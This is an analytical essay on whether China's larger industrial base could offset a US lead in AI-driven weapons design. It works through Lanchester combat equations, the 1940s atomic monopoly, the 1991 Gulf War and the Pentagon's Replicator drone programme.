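# Rival Manufacturing Capacity as a Counterweight to an AI Design Lead

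## The question and the two timelines it compares

Military power depends partly on how good a state's weapons are and partly on how many it can make. A state with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) could design weapons, guide them and direct its forces better than its rival can, an advantage called a design lead. But the rival may still have the larger industrial base, meaning the factories, shipyards, suppliers, workers and energy that a state can use to make military goods. The main example is the United States, whose companies build the most capable AI models, and China, whose factories produce nearly three times as much as America's.

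The question is whether a state with weaker AI but more factories could cancel the AI leader's advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A design lead falls short of that if a rival can overcome it with greater numbers or weaken it within a few months. The answer matters for AI policy as well as defence planning, because a government that expects a short lead to settle the balance of power has a strong reason to race and little reason to slow down for safety.

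### Two opposed positions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for the design lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human scientists) "could mean as utterly decisive a military advantage" as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

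He expects automated scientists to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two or three years would equal twenty to thirty years of normal progress, which is the gap he sees between the coalition and Iraq. He grants that a state can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up the difference elsewhere, but he thinks superintelligence would be different because it would speed up work on every weapon at once. If AI systems improve their successors fast enough, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, perhaps through hacking that shuts down a rival's forces before the leader has deployed much new hardware.

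All of this is a forecast about systems that did not exist when Aschenbrenner wrote. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He concedes that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow things down. The frictions deserve more room than he gives them, because a newly designed weapon can't destroy anything until someone manufactures it.

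In her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025), Liza Tobin noted that China's share of the world's gross manufacturing output rose from roughly 9 percent in 2001 to 35 percent in 2020, when the American share was 12 percent. She concluded that China is positioned to outproduce the United States in a prolonged conflict, and that countries strong in software but short of industry face "a bleak strategic reality". Gross output is a crude measure of wartime capacity because it counts a component again each time the component goes into a larger product, and most of the goods it counts have no military use. But the gap is so wide that her argument would hold unless a better measure shrank it a great deal.

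T.X. Hammes's *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (2025) argues that the US defence industry "simply cannot produce enough" of its current platforms and munitions for a war with China by 2027 or even 2035, whatever Congress spends. One reason, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026), is that high-end systems not designed for mass production dominate the American arsenal of survivable weapons. Hammes proposes a new generation of precision weapons that fit in shipping containers and can be mass-produced. His complaint is therefore partly about design, which gives the other camp a possible reply, because a state with better AI could use it to design weapons that ordinary factories can build.

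The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade* (2025) differs from Tobin on a long war. It holds that, for the foreseeable future, neither China nor Russia has the military power to win a protracted conflict with the United States. That judgement concerns existing military power, and the institute gives much weight to American alliances, which it also describes as at risk. Tobin is discussing what each side could produce after the fighting starts. The two could both be right about the first year of a war and still disagree about the third.

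Aschenbrenner and Tobin agree on more than their conclusions suggest. He thinks China may "outbuild the US" on the power supply for giant AI data centres, and she accepts that America leads in software. They disagree mainly about time, because he assumes that better research turns into better forces quickly enough to end the contest, while she assumes a conflict long enough for production to matter. A book from the Hoover Institution also treats a long conflict as a serious possibility. It describes an intense opening that could give way to months or years of attrition, with China holding a large advantage in making missiles, drones, ships and air defences.

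### Fielding time and response time

Defining two intervals makes the disagreement easier to handle. Fielding time is how long the leader takes to get from a working design to militarily useful numbers of the weapon in trained units. Response time is how long the rival takes, after first learning of the weapon, to have countermeasures or copies in useful numbers. A countermeasure is any device, tactic or software change that reduces the weapon's effect, and it may be much simpler than the weapon.

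Fielding time matters only relative to how long the rival needs to respond. Two years is short if the rival needs four years, but very long if it needs three months. AEI's *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (2026) argues similarly that in long wars, starting strength matters less than which side mobilises, replaces its losses and expands production faster.

The comparison also depends on when the rival finds out. Count months from the day the leader has a working design. Let *F* be the fielding time, *K* the month in which the rival first learns of the weapon, and *R* the response time. The leader has the weapon in numbers from month *F*, and the rival has its answer in month *K + R*. The period in which the leader enjoys an unanswered advantage is therefore

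window = *K + R − F*.

Some illustrative values, in months, show how much *K* matters:

| Case | *F* | *K* | *R* | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rival, design leaks at once | 24 | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Fast rival, design leaks at once | 24 | 0 | 3 | −21 |
| Fast rival, secret holds until first use | 24 | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow rival, secret holds until first use | 24 | 24 | 48 | 48 |

A negative window means that the rival's response is ready before the leader has the weapon in large numbers. If the weapon stays secret until first use, *K* equals *F* and the two cancel, so the window equals the response time. Secrecy lets the leader stockpile the weapon before using it, which makes slow procurement much less of a disadvantage.

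A positive window still has to be long enough to win the conflict at hand. Three months of superiority might decide a fight over an island but do very little in a four-year war.

The leader may also field a series of new weapons. Suppose one arrives every *G* months, each with the same window. If the window is at least as long as *G*, the rival never catches up. If the window is three months and *G* is twenty-four, the leader has an unanswered weapon for one-eighth of the time. Aschenbrenner, who describes new weapons repeatedly upsetting the balance, is in effect claiming that *G* will become very small. That helps the leader only if its factories and training units keep pace with the designs.

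On the rival's side, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) calculate in *Factories First* that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year to make a billion weaponised drones annually. If that is right, and if drones were an adequate answer to the new weapon, a leader that took two years to field the weapon and whose programme leaked would have no window. Both conditions are doubtful. Nobody has tested the figure, and it describes capacity to build a known kind of weapon. A rival facing something unfamiliar must first work out what it is and what would stop it.

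### When the response clock starts

The rival's timeline can start at a leak, a visible test or first use. First use comes last and gives the rival the most information, since it can study wreckage and watch how the weapon behaves. A test may reveal only that the weapon works, but the rival's engineers can learn from that alone which line of research to fund.

A leak can come before the weapon exists. Aschenbrenner himself describes security at American AI companies as so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Such a theft would shrink the design lead behind all the leader's weapons, not just one. The Institute for National Strategic Studies finds that China's research institutions still rely heavily on stolen intellectual property and would need years or decades to work as well without it. Estimates of response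 time based on how quickly China has caught up before may therefore be too short if the leader keeps its secrets.

A weapon gets harder to keep secret as the stockpile grows. A prototype can be built in a laboratory, but fielding the weapon in useful numbers requires suppliers, test ranges, depots and thousands of people who know how to use it. Training with the weapon risks exposing it, but a leader that hides it completely may find on the first day of war that it does not work as planned.

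### The atomic monopoly

The United States once held a weapon that no other state had, and the dates are well known. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and used two against Japan the next month. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. Declassified American figures give the size of the US stockpile at the end of each year:

| End of year | US nuclear weapons | Months since the first test |
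|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 5 |
| 1946 | 9 | 17 |
| 1947 | 13 | 29 |
| 1948 | 50 | 41 |
| 1949 | 170 | 53 |

The United States had fewer than fifteen bombs for more than half of its nuclear monopoly. Two had been enough to matter against Japan, which was already close to defeat, but the threshold for "useful numbers" was surely higher against a country the size of the Soviet Union. If the threshold is set at fifty, the fielding time was roughly forty-one months, which left only about eight months in which America had both a monopoly and a substantial stockpile. Its advantage continued after the Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had tested only one device and still had to build an arsenal.

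The Soviet Union had also started before the July test. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American design. The stolen information shortened the research, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years, largely because it had to find uranium and build the reactors and plants to make plutonium.

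Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the atomic era, in which he says the holders of the new weapon had complete dominance over everyone else. The late 1940s fit that description badly, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, in the third year of the American nuclear monopoly. American leaders may have been unwilling to use the bomb, so the blockade does not prove that a more ruthless holder would have failed. In 1945 the United States had both the design lead and by far the larger industrial base, but now its rival, China, has the larger one. This weakens the case for expecting a longer monopoly next time.

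### How large the AI gap is now

Estimates from 2026 put China months behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) forecasts that China will "within months" match Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help.

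Rhodium's forecast implies a rough estimate of the gap. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated an early version of Mythos in March 2026. The forecast discusses events in July, so it came at least four months later. If "within months" means another two to eight months, the gap in this kind of capability is six months to a year. This estimate is an interpretation of a forecast, not a measurement, but it is well within Epoch AI's range.

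Aschenbrenner's main claim is about a lead of one to three years, and a lead of six to twelve months reaches the low end of that range at most. The shorter lead would be decisive only under his more extreme assumption that AI progress becomes so fast that vastly superior systems arrive within months of human-level ones.

Model comparisons miss much of what makes up a design lead. They usually cover only released models, and an American laboratory may have a better one in private. They also rate the quality of a single model, which gives little indication of how many copies a state can run. Rhodium Group reports that US export controls on chips keep China's total AI computing power substantially below America's. That gap would matter a great deal if weapons design came to depend on millions of automated engineers working in parallel. China also keeps its models close to America's partly through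 distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and through computing power rented abroad, both of which Washington could restrict.

Other omitted factors favour China. A model that scores well on software tasks contributes nothing to a missile until engineers build it in, and China has concentrated on using cheap, slightly weaker models in industry. For drones, the Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* judges that a sound industrial strategy for components matters more in the short to medium run than dominance in chips. China already makes chips close enough to the leading edge, and any difference probably won't matter much before 2030. The gap between the two countries' weapons could therefore be smaller than the gap between their best models, but it could be larger if America uses its advantage in computing power for military research.

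### The steps of the estimate

The remaining steps, in order, are these:

1. Estimate what a design lead is worth in combat.
2. Estimate how long the leader takes to field a new weapon in numbers.
3. Estimate how long the rival takes to counter or copy it.
4. Measure how much the rival's industrial base could build.
5. Compare what each side pays per unit.
6. Check which inputs each side buys from the other.
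7. Decide how long a war to assume.
8. Judge whether the rival's factories would survive attack.
9. Allow for AI that speeds up production itself.
10. Combine the ranges and find which of them the answer depends on most.

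## Estimating what a design lead is worth in combat

Comparing a design lead with factory output requires a common unit. A convenient one is the offset, the number of rival weapons that each of the leader's weapons can match. An offset of three means that 300 of the leader's aircraft are an even match for 900 of the rival's.

The offset depends partly on the lethality ratio, which is how many times faster one side's average unit destroys enemy units than the other side's does. Better guidance raises the ratio, and so does stealth, because the enemy destroys stealthy aircraft more slowly. The offset also depends on how much numbers matter in the kind of battle the two sides fight. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the standard equations for this during the First World War.

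### Why numbers can count twice

Suppose the leader has *L* units and the rival has *N*, and every unit can see and shoot at every enemy. Each rival unit destroys *k* of the leader's units a day. Each of the leader's units destroys *a* times as many, where *a* is the lethality ratio. The numbers on each side then fall at these rates:

d*L*/d*t* = −*kN*

d*N*/d*t* = −*akL*

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time and leaves *N* d*N* = *aL* d*L*. Integrating both sides gives

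*N*² − *aL*² = constant.

Because the constant never changes sign, only one side can reach zero. If *N*² starts larger than *aL*², the leader runs out of units. Fighting strength is therefore lethality times the square of numbers, a result known as the Lanchester square law. In MacKay's example, one side has twice as many units and the other side's units are three times as effective. Their strengths are four and three, so the larger side wins with half its units left.

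Under the square law, a lethality ratio of *a* offsets a numerical disadvantage of only √*a*, because a bigger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to spread its fire across. A leader facing three times its own numbers therefore needs a lethality ratio of nine to break even.

### Duels and blind fire

The linear law applies when units fight one against one, so the larger side's extra units have to wait their turn. The leader loses one unit for every *a* it destroys, however many are waiting, so *N* − *aL* stays constant and the rival must outnumber the leader by the full lethality ratio to offset its advantage. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting ability under the square law but not under the linear one.

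The linear law also describes two sides shelling areas where they cannot see individual targets. Blind fire hits more units when the area contains more of them, which cancels the benefit a larger force gets from spreading the enemy's fire. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand fighting and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

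Many battles fall between the two. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) includes a model that follows the square law when forces are small and approaches the linear law as they grow. A large drone force could behave similarly once it had more aircraft than its launch sites, radio links or controllers could bring into the fight at once.

### 300 aircraft against 950

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examine whether AI favours quality or quantity. Their main example appears in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. One side has 300 extremely capable autonomous fighters with a nine-to-one advantage, and the other has 950 cheaper aircraft. The choice of law decides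 the winner:

| Law | Leader's strength | Rival's strength | Winner | Winner's surviving aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 950² = 902,500 | Rival | about 304 |
| Linear | 9 × 300 = 2,700 | 950 | Leader | about 194 |

ScienceBlog's claim that the cheaper swarm wins "every time" is too strong, even under the square law. The rival needs 900 aircraft to break even and has only 50 more than that. In a model that includes chance, the weaker side can win if luck makes the two sides equal at some point in the battle.

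The rival also has to bring all 950 aircraft into the same fight. If it sends two waves of 475, the leader destroys the first and still has about 255, then destroys the second and has about 200 left. A rival with many factories but few airfields near the fighting could easily end up attacking in waves.

A mixed case, which *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) mentions, may be closer to what an AI leader hopes for. The leader aims at targets it can see while the rival fires blindly into an area. The rival's fire becomes less effective as the leader's numbers fall, because fewer targets remain in the area. Solving the equations for this case shows that the leader wins if *aL*² is more than half of *N*², taking *a* as the ratio at the start of the battle. Here is the lethality ratio that 300 aircraft would need to beat 950:

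| Kind of fighting | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| Both sides aim at targets they can see | 10.0 |
| Only the leader can see its targets | 5.0 |
| One-on-one duels | 3.2 |

AI that improves sensors on both sides would make numbers more valuable by moving combat towards the square law, but AI that lets only the leader see its opponent would make them less valuable.

There is little evidence about which law real battles follow. Loss records from air combat in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam do not fit the square law. The Dupuy Institute, which uses historical battles to test combat models, has written about the "base of sand" problem, the modellers' term for knowing too little about how combat works to support their models.

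USNI's *Bigger Fleets Win* reports that the larger fleet won 25 of 28 naval wars, and that a smaller fleet with better technology won the other three. This is weaker evidence for size over technology than it seems, because a state rich enough to build the larger fleet could often afford good ships as well. Estimating the value of a technical lead would require knowing how often the smaller fleet won when it clearly had one, which the count doesn't show.

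### Kill ratios and the Me 262

ScienceBlog describes each of the 300 fighters as able to kill nine enemies for every one lost. That is a kill ratio, and it equals the lethality ratio only if the two sides have equal numbers or fight in duels. Under the square law, the kill ratio at any moment is

kill ratio = *a* × *L*/*N*.

Suppose the leader has 300 aircraft, the rival has 950, and the lethality ratio is nine in the leader's favor. The leader starts out destroying 2.8 aircraft for each one it loses. By the end, the rival has lost 646 aircraft and the leader all 300, a ratio of 2.2. Someone who mistook that ratio for the lethality ratio would badly underrate the leader's aircraft. It would also be a mistake to read the lethality ratio of nine as a kill ratio. To start out killing nine for each one lost, the 300 would need a lethality ratio of about 28, and they would then win easily.

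Burdette and colleagues base their figure of a nine-to-one advantage on the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, against the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang in March and April 1945. They suggest this is probably about as large an advantage as any side could have over a sophisticated opponent. Under the square law, a threefold advantage in numbers would have been enough to match the jets, since the square root of nine is three.

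Two months at the end of a war Germany was losing are a weak basis for a ceiling on what a design lead is worth. Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, its jets were mainly trying to shoot down bombers, and Allied fighters often caught them taking off or landing. The estimate also depends heavily on which aircraft an analyst counts. On 18 March 1945, according to the usual figures, 37 Me 262s attacked 1,221 bombers and 632 escorting fighters, shooting down twelve bombers and one fighter for the loss of three jets.

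Counting every Allied aircraft as an opponent gives a kill ratio of 4.3 against odds of fifty to one, which the square law converts into a lethality ratio of more than 200. Counting only fighters gives a lethality ratio of less than six. The higher figure is absurd because most of the 1,853 Allied aircraft never got near a jet, and it shows how badly the square law can mislead when only part of a force is fighting. A lethality ratio of nine is plausible for a whole generation of aircraft technology, though the evidence doesn't rule out a higher one.

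### Adding production

The rival's numbers can grow after the leader has built its better weapon. Suppose neither side has suffered losses yet. Under the square law, the rival draws level when its total equals √*a* times the leader's total, which happens after

months = (√*a* × leader's stock − rival's stock) ÷ (rival's monthly output − √*a* × leader's monthly output).

Take a leader with 1,000 weapons that builds 200 a month, and a rival with 2,000 that builds 1,000 a month. If the lethality ratio is nine, the rival needs (3,000 − 2,000) ÷ (1,000 − 600) = 2.5 months. By then the leader has 1,500 weapons and the rival has 4,500. Other lethality ratios give very different answers:

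| Lethality ratio | Months until the rival draws level |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 10 |
| 20 | about 23 |
| 25 | never |

The rival builds five times as many weapons as the leader. If the lethality ratio is 25, each of the leader's weapons offsets five of the rival's, so the rival never catches up through production alone. If the ratio is just below 25, a small error in estimating it changes the estimated time to catch up by a year or more. The threshold is much lower in duels. There, the rival would never catch up at a lethality ratio of nine, because it would need to build more than nine times as many weapons as the leader.

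The formula assumes that the leader's whole stock has the improved design, so it overstates the strength of a leader that has only just started making it. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the leader attacks right away. On the first day the leader's strength is 9 × 1,000², or nine million, against the rival's four million, and it could win an all-out battle with about 745 weapons left. After two and a half months the two sides would be evenly matched. A leader that understood this would be under pressure to attack early, and the rival would have a reason to avoid battle until its factories had caught up.

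The German Panther of the Second World War was in many ways a better tank than the Soviet T-34, but in 1943 the Soviet Union built 24,000 T-34s and Germany only 1,800 Panthers, according to a Hoover Institution article. To offset that difference, the Panther would have needed a lethality ratio of about 13 in duels and 178 under the square law. In the Kursk operation, Germany lost 1,612 armoured vehicles and the Soviet Union more than 6,000, a kill ratio of almost four. Germany also built thousands of other tanks, so the overall contest was less lopsided than the comparison of Panthers and T-34s suggests, but a kill ratio of four would still not have been enough.

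### Whether better AI keeps raising lethality

The maximum lethality ratio depends on whether each improvement in AI keeps producing much better weapons. Several physical limits suggest that returns will shrink. For example, if the rival's missiles already hit 60 percent of the time, perfect guidance would make the leader's missiles only 1.7 times as effective. Good guidance is also getting cheaper. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones that use pixel lock, which keeps a weapon on a target's image and was long confined to costlier weapons. A rival doesn't need the best AI if a cheap chip could guide its weapons nearly as well.

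The number of missiles an aircraft can carry also limits what a better design is worth. The Diplomat's *Future War: Why Quantity Will Trump Quality* (2014) imagines an American F-22 stealth fighter against ten older jets and concludes that the F-22 would run out of missiles. It normally carries eight air-to-air missiles, so even if each one destroyed a jet, two would remain. Better AI might choose the eight targets better, or direct missiles launched by other aircraft, but someone still has to build and carry those missiles.

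Stealth improvements bring diminishing returns because the distance at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the radar energy the aircraft reflects. To halve that distance, a designer has to cut the reflection by a factor of sixteen. AI may find shapes and materials that human engineers have missed, but each further halving requires another sixteenfold cut.

Burdette and colleagues put more weight on limits to information. They expect AI to help a force find its enemy by combining data from many sensors, but also to help the enemy hide. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. They argue partly that combining sensor data is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. That is a weak reason to expect saturation, since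 software often finds good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. Their better argument is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. For example, more computing power won't help it distinguish a decoy from a real launcher if the two look the same to every available sensor.

None of these limits rules out a large overall lead, because modest improvements multiply. Suppose AI makes a force 1.7 times better at finding targets, at firing quickly, at hitting what it fires at and at surviving. Its lethality ratio would be more than eight. This is the best reason to doubt that returns will saturate early. But the leader would have to improve everything at once, which Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence but which AI has yet to demonstrate in weapons.

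Superior weapons can also weaken an enemy without hitting anything. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* (Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker, 2024) argues that they cause virtual attrition, the fighting power an enemy loses by protecting itself, for example by keeping its ships farther from the battle or assigning fighters to guard its bases. Clark's *"Virtual Attrition" and Victory in Maritime Warfare* applies the idea to war at sea. The Falklands War of 1982 shows how strong the effect can be. After a British nuclear submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano, Argentina kept its main surface warships out of the fighting for the rest of the war.

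In the RAND example, the rival would lose its advantage if it held back just 51 of its 950 aircraft to protect other targets, so virtual attrition is a serious objection to counting only kills. But cheap weapons cause it too. Ukraine, which had hardly any navy, used missiles and small uncrewed boats to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its main base in Crimea. Any weapon that an enemy fears and can't easily stop has this effect, so it adds to the leader's offset only where the leader's weapons are more frightening than the rival's.

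Better coordination may also give a lasting advantage. A force that moves faster can catch the rival's units in separate groups, and the example of the two waves shows how much that is worth. The United States has already used AI in planning on a large scale. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and that AI tools helped them combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. We can't tell from the total how many targets they would have struck without AI. Supply soon limits even good planning, since striking 13,000 targets takes at least that many weapons unless some weapons hit more than one.

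Burdette and colleagues doubt that AI will allow one headquarters to run everything. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, so both would still have decisions to make however capable their software became. A rival with slightly weaker AI could divide decisions the same way and get much of the same benefit.

Hacking could have a larger effect, because it can disable many weapons at once. Under the square law, shutting down half the rival's force throughout a battle equals quadrupling the leader's lethality ratio. Burdette and colleagues think AI will eventually help defenders more by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it, although the AI systems that guard a network are also a new target for attackers. Until the rival has removed these flaws, hacking may work unusually well for the leader, and that period could come early in a war.

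Lanchester's equations cannot put a useful value on a wholly new kind of weapon that the rival has no means of fighting. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, could produce "wonder weapons" that overwhelm intelligence systems and cyber defences. The same problem already arises with ordinary weapons. The Hoover Institution notes that drone swarms can't destroy hardened or deeply buried targets, so a thousand small drones are worth no more than one against a deep bunker. But the leader would need a weapon of this kind that mattered for the whole war and that the rival couldn't avoid by fighting differently.

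### The 1991 Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. By Stephen Biddle's count, the Coalition lost about 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. If a technological lead of twenty or thirty years kept losses that low, a design lead of similar size could be worth far more than nine to one.

Biddle, a political scientist, rejected this reading in *Victory misunderstood* (1996). He argued that advanced technology alone could not explain such low losses, because American Marines in old tanks without thermal sights also suffered very few. Iraqi troops had made serious mistakes. Many had piled sand in front of their armoured vehicles instead of digging them in properly, which gave little protection and made the vehicles easier to find. Some had no sentries far enough forward to warn of an attack. In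 the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), he again attributed the result to the combination of Iraqi mistakes and advanced technology, which made those mistakes more damaging.

Computer simulations of the tank battle of 73 Easting supported him. American losses rose sharply when analysts removed key American technology, and they also rose when analysts kept the technology but corrected the Iraqi mistakes. Simulations depend on their builders' assumptions, so this is weaker evidence than the Marines' record, but both indicate that the value of a design lead depends heavily on how well the other side fights.

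Critics replied that Biddle gave too little credit to air power. Coalition aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the main ground attack, destroying equipment and persuading many soldiers to desert or surrender. In the critics' view, technology had largely won the war before the tanks met. Biddle answered that several Republican Guard units stayed and fought, with enough surviving armour to cause much heavier losses if they had used it well. That seems right about the ground battles, but it doesn't show how many more Iraqi units would have fought without the bombing.

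The war also offers evidence for both sides of the saturation debate. More than a hundred Iraqi aircraft fled to Iran, a case of virtual attrition because Iraq could no longer use them. Yet Coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud missile forces, and a survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. The Iraqis hid the launchers, moved them quickly and used decoys. The most advanced air force in the world failed at this against a weak opponent, so Burdette and colleagues have good reason to take deception seriously.

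The Gulf War is a poor test of quality against quantity because the Coalition was not outnumbered and Iraq could not replace its losses in a war that lasted six weeks. China would probably make fewer tactical mistakes than Iraq did, although its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. It also may not be as far behind technologically. Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI will not give the United States the kind of advantage it once had in stealth and precision weapons, because affordable versions are spreading to its adversaries. The 1991 result is best treated as an example of what a large lead can achieve under nearly ideal conditions.

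### A range for the offset

A lethality ratio of two to nine is a reasonable range for an AI lead of six to twelve months. The upper end is generous, since the lead would have to be worth as much as the move from propellers to jets. The lower end covers the case where the rival's guidance is already good enough for most targets.

Those ratios give an offset of 1.4 to 3 under the square law and 2 to 9 in duels. Air combat records do not support a pure square law, but modern weapons let many units fire at the same target, so pure duels are unlikely too. A fair estimate is that each of the leader's weapons offsets 1.5 to 5 of the rival's, most likely 2 to 3. A crippling cyberattack or an entirely new kind of weapon could push the offset above 5.

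## Estimating how fast the leader can field weapons in numbers

An offset of two or three has no effect until trained units have the better weapon. The best public evidence on how long that takes comes from Replicator, a Pentagon programme that set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. The Pentagon started it to counter China's advantage in numbers, so it closely matches this case.

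Fielding time has five stages. Officials select a design and sign a contract for it. The manufacturer then builds the weapon, while engineers integrate its software with the radios, command systems and other weapons that it has to work with. The last stage is delivery to units, which must learn to use, repair and resupply it. Production and software integration can overlap, so a reasonable approximation is

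*F* = selection + contract + the longer of production and software + delivery.

Suppose selection takes 6 months, the contract 3 and delivery 6. Between the contract and delivery, production takes 10 months and software work takes 18, and the two run in parallel. Fielding then takes 33 months. Cutting the software work to 6 months would save only 8 months, because production would still take 10. Halving production time alone would save nothing.

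### Replicator's first two years

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of attritable systems by August 2025. Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders accept losing them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Hicks later put the cost at $1 billion over two fiscal years. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, ran the programme. Replicator had no budget line of its own and began with money taken from other programmes.

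The best-known weapon the programme chose was the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. The Pentagon named it publicly in May 2024. A second group, announced in November 2024, included two small reconnaissance drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100. The programme also bought Altius-600 attack drones for the Marine Corps, uncrewed boats for the Navy, and software to let different machines work together.

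In Brookings' panel discussion *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase until the middle of 2025, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. The exact target and total are secret. But if the target of "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Replicator had delivered less than half of its target when Allen left, a month or two before the deadline.

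Officials nevertheless called Replicator a success. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth testified in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands of systems. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*, a defence official spoke in August of a "successful transition" to the armed services but declined to give the programme's status or cost.

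Allen had a better argument from an Army brigade commander, who told Allen's office that his brigade had owned no modern drones a year earlier and that the new ones had been among its most lethal weapons in recent exercises. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing faults that still needed fixing. Allen thought the Replicator programme was good at getting units started, but that land forces probably needed about ten times what it had delivered.

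### Where the time went

The main criticisms appear in Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Some of the systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them. Others were unreliable, or were too expensive or too slow to make in the quantities needed. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack.

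Aditi Kumar, formerly the Defense Innovation Unit's second-in-command, defended Replicator's choice of unproven designs. The program deliberately combined weapons that were ready to scale with designs from newer companies, whose factories might prove useful later. That is a sensible way to build an industry over ten years, but it causes delays if the aim is to have weapons in two. Even the mature designs were slow to scale. Ukraine was already using the Switchblade 600, yet Kumar recalled that its maker was still producing it in single digits when Replicator began.

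Kumar largely agreed with the critics about software. When Hicks announced the target, Kumar and others concentrated on hardware and only later saw that software was the harder problem. The team spent about six months collecting test and operational data from separate parts of the Pentagon before engineers could develop the autonomy they wanted. Kumar also described a jump in complexity when about 30 vehicles operate together. A force of thousands may therefore have to fight in many small groups for some time, which would reduce its value.

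Testing takes time too, because engineers have to find out why things go wrong. In a trial off California in the summer of 2025, a software fault caused two uncrewed boats to collide. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

People who worked with the programme gave The Washington Times other explanations, including slow procurement rules, wildfires near Californian factories, and neglect by the Trump administration when it took office. Many spoke anonymously and had a stake in who got the blame. None said how many months of delay each problem had caused.

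The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (2025) divides the internal obstacles into the paperwork for approving military requirements and budgets, and the work the armed services must do after a weapon arrives, such as changing their doctrine, organisation, training and facilities. In November 2025, Hegseth announced the end of the old requirements process, which should shorten selection but does not address the obstacles after delivery.

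The study stresses that cooperation between the Pentagon, Congress and private companies helped. Kumar said it helped that senior leaders concentrated on one problem, that the armed services bought the weapons themselves, and that different offices planned the purchases, tests and tactics at the same time. She also credited Congress with providing larger and more flexible funding. These measures probably saved time, but the study's own evidence of success was the Defense Innovation Unit's statement that it was on track to deliver the planned quantity by August 2025.

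### Precise mass and the Pacific

Replicator was partly a bet on precise mass, the political scientist Michael Horowitz's term for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. Horowitz, a Pentagon official when the programme began, made the case for precise mass in the essay *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024). Accuracy used to be so expensive that a military had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Commercial electronics, cheap sensors and AI have lowered the cost, so a military can now afford many accurate weapons. Horowitz wants these to supplement advanced aircraft and submarines, not replace them.

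If he is right, fielding times should fall, because a factory can start making a simple drone from commercial parts much sooner than a stealth bomber. But simple weapons would also help a rival with more factories, just as numbers helped the side with 950 cheap aircraft against 300 better ones in Burdette and colleagues' comparison.

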